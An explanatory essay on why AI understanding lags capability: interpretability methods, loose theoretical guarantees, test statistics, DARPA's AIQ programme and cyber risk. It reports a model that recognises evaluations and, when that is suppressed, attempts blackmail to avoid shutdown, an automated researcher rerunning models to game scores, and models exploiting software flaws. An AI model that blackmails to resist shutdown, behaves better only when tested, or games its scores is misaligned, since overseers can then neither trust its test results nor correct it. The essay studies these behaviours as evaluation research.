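Developers can lower a model's loss or raise its reward without knowing how it gets its answers, so a company can release a much more capable model while learning almost nothing new about how it works. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 research agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, compares this to alchemy because researchers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope the properties they want will emerge.

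An overview on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, compares models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also arise without anybody programming them. If anything, the comparison overstates how hard models are to study, because AI researchers can record every neuron in a model, replay the same moment and change one connection at a time, and biologists can't do any of this with a brain. The lack of a design explains why AI researchers have to work backwards from the finished model, but it doesn't explain why they find this so difficult.

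### Many concepts share the same neurons

At each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Models seem to represent a concept as a particular combination of many of these numbers, called a direction, rather than as a single number, which would be easier to interpret. They also seem to use more directions than there are numbers in the list.

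Two numbers allow only two perpendicular directions, but a model can use them to represent three concepts by spacing the concepts' directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, measuring along either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. If the next step sets negative values to zero, this error disappears, so the scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Longer lists have far more room. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. With 25 concepts active at once, the interference with any other reading is about √25 × 0.01 = 0.05, small compared with a signal of 1. Researchers call this packing superposition. It is efficient, but it makes the model hard to interpret because each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda noted in 2024 that the concepts people can interpret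 are usually combinations of extremely many neurons. A neuron-by-neuron diagram of the model's workings is therefore too big to follow.

### Dictionaries and graphs

Interpretability researchers have tried to undo superposition by learning a dictionary of directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the residual streams (h) of a finished model:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_d z$$

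The list z is much longer than h, and ReLU sets its negative entries to zero. Each entry in z measures how active one feature is, and each column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h, and the second penalises using many features at once. If this works, a few active features account for most of h. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, as "Golden Gate Bridge". They have to do this for every feature, and training the dictionary also takes a lot of compute.

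A dictionary lists the parts but doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to show this, and described them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a more interpretable substitute for some of the model's components, built from features like the ones in a dictionary. They then ran a prompt through this "replacement model" and held fixed which earlier tokens each attention head drew on. This let them calculate each feature's direct effect on a later one by simple multiplication and add up the effects. The strongest links form a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer. For a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the graph might run from "web" to "spider" to "eight".

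The graphs have revealed some real structure. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) highlights the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But the method's developers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were the successes. A graph also describes the replacement model, which may get the same answer as the original model in a different way. In a toy model whose workings researchers already knew, this kind of replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

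Some groups lowered their expectations in 2025, mainly because the dictionaries were not proving useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in March that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. In its tests, they had done worse at spotting harmful requests than a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples. This undercut the hope that dictionaries would soon be the best tool for practical safety work, though they still had a use because a probe can only find what someone has already thought to label. Work on attribution graphs continued, and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended it.

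### What can a model put into words?

The biggest recent advance came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

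$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or any later one. Multiplying a residual stream by this matrix and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that this internal state tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. Each token has its own direction, and the "J-space" consists of all combinations of a small number of these directions.

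In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the output.

They also tested whether the J-space causes what the model reports. They split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they prompted the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one of the two parts with the matching part for a different item before the model answered. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength.

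In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked about the language, the model answered that it was French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued writing in Spanish. The information the model used to write was apparently separate from the information it could report.

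That makes it risky to rely on a model's own explanations. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same group in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it added them. They point out that people do this too.

The lens has many limits, most of which Gurnee and colleagues list. It can only name concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense either. Nobody can say in advance which tasks will use the J-space, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

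Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. In the same commentary, he predicts that the lens will help auditors form hypotheses but will also raise many false alarms and miss some important things. He adds that basically no existing technique can reliably flag everything that matters. His assessment seems right. Researchers can now read something meaningful from a large commercial model quite easily, but they can't tell how much they are missing.

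### Mathematical guarantees are too loose

A good enough theory might tell researchers how a network will behave without their having to look inside. Classical learning theory does offer guarantees. If a network can compute M different functions and trains on n independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error in training} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

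A network that learns clock arithmetic from 4,000 sums might have 200,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits. It would then have 2 to the power 6.4 million possible settings, so ln M is at most about 4.4 million. The last term comes to about 23.5, so the formula gives an upper limit of 2,350% on the share of new sums the network gets wrong. This limit is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. In practice, the network can get nearly all new sums right.

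The formula does slightly better for large language models, because they train on so much data. For a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens) with 16 bits per parameter, the last term is about 0.53. The model could then guess the next token wrong up to 53 percentage points more often on new text than in training, so the formula is still useless. This figure also assumes that every token is an independent example, but tokens in the same document are related. If each 1,000-token document counts as one independent example instead, the figure rises to over 1,600 points.

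The bound is loose because M counts every function the network could compute, including ones that memorise the training data and answer everything else at random. If researchers could show that the learned function fits into a hundredth of the space, the last term would be ten times smaller. But to show that, they would need to know how simple the learned function is, which is a large part of what they are trying to find out. Loose bounds are therefore as much a result of the lag as a cause of it. Even a tight bound, like a scaling law, would cover only average error on data like the training data.

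### New methods, closed models and slow research

Changes in training can make findings about a model out of date. Gurnee and colleagues gave a pretrained model and its post-trained version a message from a user whose pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Partway through reading the message, the pretrained model's J-space held words like "pain" and "feels", while the post-trained model's held "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". A researcher who had studied only the pretrained model would have missed these warning words.

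Developers now also turn models into agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps. *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams from the US defence research agency DARPA, points out that this changes the question from why a model produced a token to why a system took a series of actions. It also warns that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". Still, some of what researchers already know remains valid when a new method is introduced. For example, the J-space was already present in the pretrained model, and post-training mostly changed its contents.

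Outside researchers have limited access to frontier models. Gurnee and colleagues could study Claude's internal activations, whereas most researchers have to use smaller models whose weights are public. DARPA promises university teams access to frontier models, which should help. However, Anthropic's own researchers had full access when they built attribution graphs, and they still got satisfying answers for only a quarter of prompts. If every company opened its models, more people would work on the problem, but they would face the same difficulty.

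Research also takes longer than the gap between model releases. Grants and programme phases commonly last from 18 months to five years. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the paper on its J-space came out in July 2026. By August 2026, other researchers were publishing experiments with Sonnet 5. A three-year grant to study Sonnet 4.5 that started on the day of its release would have been less than a third complete by then.

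How much slow funding matters depends on what the grant is for. An audit of one model loses most of its value when a newer model replaces that model. Findings about general mechanisms stay useful longer. Researchers described induction heads in 2022 and were still finding them in other models in 2026. Methods can also stay useful, since anyone with access to a new model's activations can compute a Jacobian lens for it. Slow funding is therefore a better argument against long grants to study particular models than against fundamental research.

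### Does engineering need theory?

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, over a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was therefore exaggerating when he wrote in April 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI was "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Perhaps AI developers can build first and explain later, as engineers did in the industrial revolution.

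Steam power also shows that research can make a technology safer before anyone has a full theory of it. In the 1830s, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why steamboat boilers kept exploding. The institute's investigators burst boilers under controlled conditions. These experiments were fairly narrow, but they ruled out some popular explanations well before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

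The best reply to the comparison with boilers is that models, unlike boilers, can behave differently when someone is testing them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which it learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. However, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario, and in 71% of runs its written reasoning called the situation a test. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

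The model still refused in the other 167 runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But an engineer who had seen only the first 180 runs would have concluded that the model doesn't blackmail people. Examining the model's internals showed why the test was misleading, which repeating the test could not have done.

Experience can stand in for theory when failures are common enough to study and a test closely resembles real use. Both conditions held for boilers, whose failures killed many people. They also hold for many everyday faults in AI models, such as getting a date wrong, and developers can probably keep fixing these without understanding much. The case for theory is strongest for failures that are rare or that appear only when a model doesn't classify the situation as a test.

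### Could AI close the gap?

If AI systems can do research, the progress that widens the gap might also help to close it. The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

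For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and posted the score where the others could see it. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

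The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero instead of 40%.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on benchmarks Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviours, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea for all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, Claude closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. Giving Claude a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

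Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. Claude could try again after every result, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. Claude's figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the maximum of many noisy measurements is biased upwards. A fairer test would have let the researchers run experiments for two days as well. It might still have favoured Claude, which cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

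The check for whether Claude's methods had damaged the models' other abilities was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by around 10 points in half of them, but these drops passed the check because the samples were too small to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of Claude's 1,601 methods as cheating, though they reported none of these as results. In most of the 39, Claude reran the same model to try to get a higher score by luck.

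In a separate experiment, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but the training aimed directly at this audit, while Anthropic's full training had many other goals.

The study measured whether AI can fix known problems, not whether it can explain them. Of Claude's methods for reducing flattery, 98% were variations on an approach already in the literature. Claude had to write down its reasoning before it saw any results, but the score depended only on whether the method worked. This kind of research could widen the gap between capability and understanding by producing hundreds of effective fixes that nobody has time to explain.

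To automate interpretability in the same way, researchers would need a score for how good an explanation is. DARPA warns that automated systems could otherwise generate fluent explanations that don't match what the model is doing. Swap experiments like the one with Spanish and French are a possible starting point. If an explanation identifies the right representation, researchers should be able to use it to predict what will happen when they replace that representation. A computer can check the prediction regardless of how convincing the explanation sounds.

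## Can test results predict or guarantee what a model will do?

Developers who can't explain how a model works can still test it. A good test predicts fairly well how the model will score on more questions of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about a larger model, a different kind of question or a rare failure, and mathematicians have so far done little to improve predictions in these cases.

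### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply only at around 13 billion parameters. They argued that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, a company could test a series of harmless models and get no warning about the next one.

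Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the model has to get every token right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p to the power 20:

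| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Expected score on 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 49 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 143 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 327 |

The model's error rate per token falls by a third between the first two rows, but the test score barely changes, and then it rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for sums that were nearly right, scores improved smoothly with size. They also created apparent jumps in the performance of image networks just by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

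Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility, and later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' test scores with their pretraining loss. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Induction heads also form fairly suddenly inside a model, regardless of how the model is scored.

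Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, a problem Schaeffer and others described in 2024. As a model grows, the probability it gives the right answer might rise from 10% to 30%. If the probability it gives one wrong answer rises from 5% to 35%, the model will start choosing that answer and still score zero on the question. To predict the score, researchers would have to forecast how all these probabilities change.

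A smooth measure makes prediction possible if researchers find it in time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating the logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But the method only worked for problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in many attempts, so it does not cover a dangerous task that small models never complete.

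The scoring argument is also only partly reassuring, because even if the sharp rise in scores is an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, what people can do with the model still rises sharply. A program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, so the harm it can do depends on whether the whole program is right, not on the accuracy of each token.

DARPA took the 2023 reply as settling the matter. Its call for research proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), attributed apparently sudden abilities to "uninformed evaluation based on improper scoring metrics". *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), the programme for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, still cited the debate as a sign of how little researchers could predict, a fairer reading of the evidence than DARPA's.

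### What an ordinary test supports

Suppose a model answers 340 of 400 questions correctly, which is 85%. If someone drew those questions at random from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score on the whole pool is about

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.85 \pm 0.035$$

Halving this margin would take 1,600 questions. If another model gets 352 right on a separate sample of 400, its score is three points higher. But the margin of error on the difference is nearly five points, so the second model may be no better. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference.

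The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were selected. It does not account for users asking different kinds of questions, or even the same questions in different words. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) warns that slightly rewording a question, or changing the order of its words, can produce a completely different answer.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test to choose the model. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that statisticians wanted test sets kept locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Popular ones attract millions of downloads and evaluations. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a model on the same 400 questions and publishes only the best score. If every version would get 85% in the long run and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 89.5%, which is outside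 the interval around 85%.

Rare failures need far more testing. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p) to the power n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough clean trials to make that probability 5% or less at p = 0.0001:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{0.0001} = 30{,}000$$

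If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises to about 47,000. A run of 400 trials without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 0.75%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day.

Thirty thousand short questions are cheap to run. If each trial is a long task for an agent and costs $10, 30,000 trials cost $300,000, and the developer has to repeat them for the next version of the model. The trials also have to resemble the situations in which the failure would occur, which is hard to ensure for a failure nobody has seen yet.

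### What DARPA set out to prove

DARPA announced its AI Quantified programme, or AIQ, on 29 May 2024 and published the call for proposals on 4 June. The hypothesis was that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, would let researchers guarantee what an AI system can do and say when an ability will appear, when it won't, and why. Patrick Shafto, the programme's manager, told DARPA's news service that current evaluation amounts to giving AI systems quizzes designed for people. A person who can answer a question can normally answer a reworded version, but there is no reason to assume the same of a model.

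DARPA was also concerned about security, citing research showing that simple prompts could extract thousands of characters of training data from a model at a time, and that more capable models leaked more. So a model that a defence agency had trained on sensitive documents might pass every test of usefulness and still leak them.

The programme deals with capability at three levels, each with its own kind of test:

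| Level | What the researchers have to predict |
|---|---|
| Specific problems | How a model will score on test items that the evaluators have held back, given its results on the others |
| Classes of problems | How it will do across a whole type of task, including tasks that combine several skills |
| Natural classes | Which model or design will do best on a given type of task, such as whether Llama or Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning |

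The third level is the most ambitious because it concerns what follows from a model's architecture. If researchers succeeded, they could say something about a model's behaviour before anyone trained it.

For specific problems, one of the mathematical tools DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change. Suppose a model's preferred answer leads the runner-up by a margin m, and moving the input a distance d changes that margin by at most Kd. The preferred answer then can't change for any input closer than

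$$\frac{m}{K}$$

If m is 0.4 and K is 2, one correct answer guarantees the same answer for every input within a distance of 0.2. This guarantee is much stronger than an ordinary test result because it covers inputs nobody has tried.

The difficulty is finding a small enough K. One simple method for a deep network multiplies the bounds for each layer. With 30 layers and a bound of 1.5 for each, K comes to about 190,000, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to about two millionths. Changing one word would normally move the input much further than that. Tighter methods exist, and DARPA let applicants propose others, including ones based on scaling laws, information theory and the geometry of a model's internal representations.

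DARPA split the work between mathematicians, who derive results and write software to apply them, and evaluators, who check the results on real models at scale. No organisation may do both. The rule is sensible because it stops the mathematicians from evaluating their own work, and a theorem about a simplified network can look much better in a paper than on a real model.

The programme has two phases of 18 months each. In the first, researchers work on specific problems and classes of problems, and in the second on combinations of skills and on architectures. DARPA named Llama, a family of open-weight language models from Meta, as the main test case. To show that their methods were general, researchers were also to use one of five others:

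- Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft
- ViT, which classifies images
- LLaVA or Kosmos-2, which take both images and text
- Stable Diffusion, which generates images

The evaluators would also "close" some open models by fine-tuning them, presumably to give the mathematicians models they had not already studied in detail.

### How demanding is the 5% target?

For specific problems, the mathematicians' predictions have to come within 5% of the test value. DARPA's wording could mean 5% of the score or five percentage points. The difference is small for a score of 85%, where the first reading allows predictions from roughly 81% to 89% and the second allows 80% to 90%. For a score of 10%, the first reading allows only 9.5% to 10.5%, while the second allows 5% to 15%.

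On the first reading, even a perfect theory would usually miss the target for difficult tasks. If a model's true success rate is 10%, its score on 400 questions will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. A researcher who knew the true rate exactly would predict the score to within half a point only about a quarter of the time. Doing so 95% of the time would require nearly 14,000 questions.

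The target is much easier to meet for tasks that models nearly always get right, but meeting it matters less there. Someone who predicts a perfect score for a model that fails 4% of the time is within 5% on either reading. In a hospital or an army, the difference between no failures and a 4% failure rate might decide whether anyone should use the system. The target concerns how well researchers can forecast average scores. Reaching it would be useful, but would not provide the guarantee that DARPA says high-stakes users need.

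### When did the work start, and what has it produced?

DARPA told applicants to assume a start date of 15 January 2025 in their budgets, but the work seems to have begun about four months later. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the federal award notice, records a $3,715,656 contract for the software company Kitware on 19 May 2025. Another notice in SAM Daily records $1,768,725 for the research institute SRI International on 15 May.

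HigherGov's *HR001125CE017*, a procurement database's record of the Kitware contract, gives a start date of 9 May 2025, an end date of 9 November 2026 and a possible extension to 9 May 2028. The initial term and the extension are each 18 months long, which matches the programme's two phases, so Kitware was probably still in the first phase in early October 2026, with about a month left. The record was last modified in May 2025, however, and DARPA may have changed the dates since or set different ones for other teams.

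Kitware, one of the evaluators, is building a toolkit called MAGNET, which its researchers described in *MAGNET*, a paper for a December 2025 workshop. A mathematician writes a theoretical claim and its assumptions on an "evaluation card", and the toolkit runs experiments that would confirm or refute the claim. For example, the claim might be that a model's score on one set of logic puzzles predicts its score on another to within a certain margin, and the toolkit would test this on several models. MAGNET was still a prototype at the time of the paper.

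Kitware plans to test the theories on current, full-scale models and to generate unusually difficult questions unlike those in existing tests, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). This could correct two weaknesses of the original plan, which listed fairly old models and required evaluators to take problems from existing tests where possible.

In July 2026, Shafto gave a keynote on the programme, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, at the ICML workshop in Seoul. In the abstract, he described current evaluation as almost entirely empirical, with essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform in use. He also promised to "take stock of progress after one year", which fits the programme starting in May 2025, but the abstract doesn't give any results.

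Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) adds that the keynote covered recent work in which AI translated mathematical theories into Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. This could keep the programme from relying on faulty proofs. However, Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. If a theorem assumes that a model's errors are independent, someone still has to check whether they are, and toolkits like MAGNET are meant to help with that.

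The workshop drew more than 100 papers. Its organisers, who included Kitware's Brian Hu, planned a set of challenge problems and a white paper on using theory to design benchmarks. These could help the field, but they would not show whether DARPA's hypothesis is right.

The programme has also funded research that appears under other headings. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, acknowledges AIQ support for one of its researchers and funding from the National Science Foundation, companies and philanthropists for the others. It would be hard to say how much of such a paper DARPA funded.

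DARPA has apparently not published any figures measured against the 5% target. Its programme page, *AIQ*, sets out the aims without results, and Kitware's update of August 2026 doesn't include any scores. This isn't evidence of failure, because DARPA scheduled the main evaluation for the end of the first phase. If DARPA publishes the results, they will be the first real test of the hypothesis. There is a good chance that it will publish them, because it expected most of the programme to be fundamental research without restrictions on publication.

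### Would a guarantee for an old model cover a new one?

A number calculated from Llama's parameters applies only to that version of Llama. If a theorem holds for every transformer that meets certain conditions, researchers can use it on next year's transformer, but they have to check the conditions again and recalculate the numbers. Whether this is practical depends on how much work it takes and whether the result is still tight enough to be useful.

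Some methods get worse as models grow. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it and carries the ranges from layer to layer. The ranges widen as they pass through the layers, so the bounds became looser for deeper image networks. For language models, the researchers used small open ones and applied the method only to a classifier trained on top of them to detect hate speech in Twitter posts. The guarantee therefore covers the classifier but gives little information about what the language model underneath might write.

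Other methods have improved a lot. The classical guarantee, which counts every function the network could compute, allowed 53 percentage points of extra error for a model of Chinchilla's size. If researchers can compress the model from 16 bits per parameter to 4, that figure halves to about 26, though the guarantee then covers the compressed version. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses this kind of 4-bit compression. According to the paper, work from 2024 produced the first guarantees for large language models that were not trivially loose, and later ones no longer treat the tokens in a document as independent. The paper's results favour larger models if developers increase the training data along with model size.

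These bounds would help show that a model has learned something general from its data instead of memorising it. But like scaling laws, they cover only average error, so a model that satisfies such a bound could still give dangerous medical advice.

For a closed model, researchers can sometimes avoid the problem of parameters altogether. Suppose a hospital leaves a commercial model as it is and chooses the best of 1,000 prompts, all written in advance, by trying them on 400 sample cases. The same classical formula then only has to count 1,000 possibilities:

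$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000+\ln 20}{2\times 400}} \approx 0.11$$

With 95% confidence, the error rate on new cases is at most 11 points higher than on the samples. This guarantee doesn't require looking inside the model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) develops tighter bounds for choosing prompts by using prior information about which ones are likely to work. It also warns that the number of possible prompts is enormous, so an unlimited search can still fit the samples too closely. Like the ordinary test, the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the old ones.

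Agents are a harder case, though one that hardly arises with the models DARPA named in 2024. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its inputs don't come from a fixed pool. Errors also add up over a long task. If a theorem guarantees that each step fails at most 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps could still be as high as 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole task. Even if failures were independent, an agent with a 0.1% failure rate at each step would get through all 1,000 only about 37% of the time. DARPA left combinations of skills to the second phase, but they may be the most important part of the programme for users of current models.

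Related work aims to make individual answers more dependable. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a project on guarantees for language models, though it doesn't link the money to AIQ. The team wants models to give stable answers when users rephrase questions, handle unfamiliar tasks, and resist people who try to trick them. Resistance to trickery is particularly hard to guarantee by sampling, because an attacker searches for the rare input that fails instead of drawing one at random.

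### What if the model recognises the test?

All of these statistical calculations assume that the model behaves in the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of the tests, and fails at a rate a when it recognises one and a rate b when it doesn't. The failure rate in testing is then

$$qa + (1-q)b$$

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, a is zero, and only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about b. When q is 0.9, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are informative, so they show that b is below 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. When q is 0.99, the limit is 1 in 100, and when q is 1, the trials provide no evidence about b, however many are run.

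In Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in 180 runs, which by the ordinary calculation puts its failure rate below about 1.7%. Counting only the roughly 52 runs in which its written reasoning didn't call the situation a test raises that limit to about 5.6%. When the researchers suppressed its recognition of the test, it failed about 7% of the time.

The first figure was clearly too reassuring, but neither of the last two estimates how often the model would blackmail someone in real use. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, which would leave fewer than 52 informative runs. Suppressing part of the model's internal representation may also have changed its behaviour in other ways.

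A Lipschitz-based guarantee would not have this weakness, because it covers every input within a certain distance, including inputs that don't look like a test. That is a good reason to keep looking for one, although the distances are so far much too small to be useful. AIQ, however, could meet its 5% target without detecting the weakness. For specific problems, the evaluators hold back some test items and the mathematicians predict the model's results on them from its results on the rest. If the model recognises all the items as test questions, the predictions could be almost perfect and still be wrong about what it does for its users.

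## Do a model's risks grow as it becomes more capable?

Some risks grow as models become more capable. Models have become much better at finding ways into computer systems, and they can now change people's minds in typed conversation more effectively than expert debaters. Other risks have hardly changed as models have grown, and some everyday failures, such as inventing facts, have become rarer. Governments are especially worried that models could help people with biological weapons, but the best experiment on this so far was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

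### What decides a risk?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence, and covers what was published before December 2025. The series grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for this edition.

For the most extreme risk in the survey, that AI systems escape human control, Bengio and colleagues name three conditions. The systems must be capable enough to undermine control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. The same factors, together with safeguards, give a rough formula for less extreme risks:

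$$\text{harmful events} = n \times p \times c \times (1-s)$$

Here n is exposure, the number of occasions when the harm could happen. The model's propensity, p, is the chance that it attempts the harmful act or agrees to help with it. Its capability, c, is the chance that an attempt would work, and s is the share of those attempts that safeguards stop.

Suppose a model has a million occasions to cause some harm. It attempts the harm on 1 in 1,000 of them, 10% of attempts would work, and safeguards stop half of those, which leaves 50 harmful events. The next model is four times as capable, so 40% of attempts would work. But its developer has trained it to make an attempt on only 1 occasion in 5,000, and better safeguards stop 80% of the attempts that would work. The number of harmful events falls to 16. If people use the new model five times as much because it is more useful, the number rises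 to 80.

These factors affect each other, because people use a better model more and trust it with more. Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in a year. If its error rate had halved over that year and each user had asked as many questions as before, the number of errors would still have risen by 75%.

Studies of how risk changes with capability compare different things. Some researchers train models of several sizes in the same way, which isolates the effect of size. Others compare successive commercial models, which differ in size, data and training. A third kind of study compares AI with people, or people who have AI with people who don't. This can show how much difference AI makes now, but not whether that difference is growing.

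### Cyberattacks

The clearest rise is in cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months.

In 2026 the institute reported results on harder tests that require a model to get through a whole simulated network. Tech Jack Solutions gave a second-hand account of the May results and warned that it could not check the figures against the original. Claude Mythos was reportedly the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in about three attempts out of ten. On a simulated company network, it succeeded in six attempts out of ten, up from three in April.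 The industrial control result is more informative than that increase, because with so few attempts a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance more than a third of the time. According to the same account, cyber capability was doubling about every 4.7 months.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported another jump in September. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. These are a company's claims about its own product, but the newer test at least addresses the most obvious objection to them.

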